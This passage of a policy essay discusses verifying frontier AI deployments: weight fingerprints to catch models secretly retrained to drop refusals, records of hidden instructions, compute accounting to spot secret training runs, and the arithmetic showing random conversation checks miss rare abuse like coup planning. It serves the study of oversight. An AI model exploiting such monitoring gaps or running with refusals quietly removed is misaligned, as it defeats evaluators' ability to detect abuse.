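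Evaluators would first need to confirm that the system in use is the one they tested. They could compute a fingerprint of the tested model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model's weights, and the company's servers would regularly report the fingerprints of the models they run. This would expose a model that had been secretly retrained to drop its refusals. Evaluators would also need a record of any hidden instructions, because these can change a model's behaviour without altering its weights, as the Grok case showed.

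Inspectors could also compare a company's computing power with the services it declares. If its chips ran for 100 million hours in a month and its declared services account for 92 million, inspectors can ask how the other 8 million were used. This could uncover a secret training run or a large hidden service, but it would miss a few people using a small amount of the company's computing power.

Random checks of conversations have a similar weakness. If a share f of all conversations breaks the rules and evaluators read n of them, chosen at random, their chance of finding at least one is

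1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If one conversation in 10,000 breaks the rules, a random sample of 30,000 has about a 95% chance of including one. If a small group uses only 200 conversations out of a billion to plan a coup, the same sample has about a 0.6% chance of including one, and evaluators would have to read about 15 million conversations to reach 95%. Random checks can detect widespread abuse, such as censorship or mass surveillance. To find rare and serious abuse, evaluators would do better to focus on customers with unusual permissions, models without normal refusals, and requests from security agencies.

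Companies would have to let evaluators see their customers' activity, and customers would have to accept losing some privacy. The encrypted records proposed for DNA screening might help, because they would let evaluators search for forbidden uses without reading everything else. Governments would be the hardest to persuade. An army will not let a private organisation read classified conversations, although it might accept inspectors with security clearance who report to a parliamentary committee. OpenAI's own checks on the Department of War are no substitute for such inspectors, because the department can switch to another supplier.

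Even checks on safety alone have not gone smoothly. Mowshowitz reports that companies have let evaluators in but have not given them the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. He also doubts that risk reports would restrain a company that wanted to evade them. He says Anthropic has already written one framework to comply with California's AI safety law and kept a separate policy that it treats as the real one. An evaluator who asked about secret government customers would probably meet more resistance than one who asked about training methods.

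The choice of evaluator matters too. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the White House Accord creates no common government-appointed auditor or single method of testing, so each company can look for an auditor whose standards it likes. Anthropic's own policy partly addresses this. According to Anthropic, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the company's choice of reviewers. This gives reviewers some independence from managers, but the company decided the trust's powers.

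The Toda Peace Institute argues that frontier AI needs oversight by a body that countries outside a coalition of democracies also see as legitimate. It proposes that the United Nations design verification methods for periods of low trust, drawing on arms control experience, and that the countries most exposed to biological and cyber attacks help set the standards. Unlike a company's auditor, such a body could examine how governments use AI as well as how companies build it. It would need access to American laboratories, but VOA reports that Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation".
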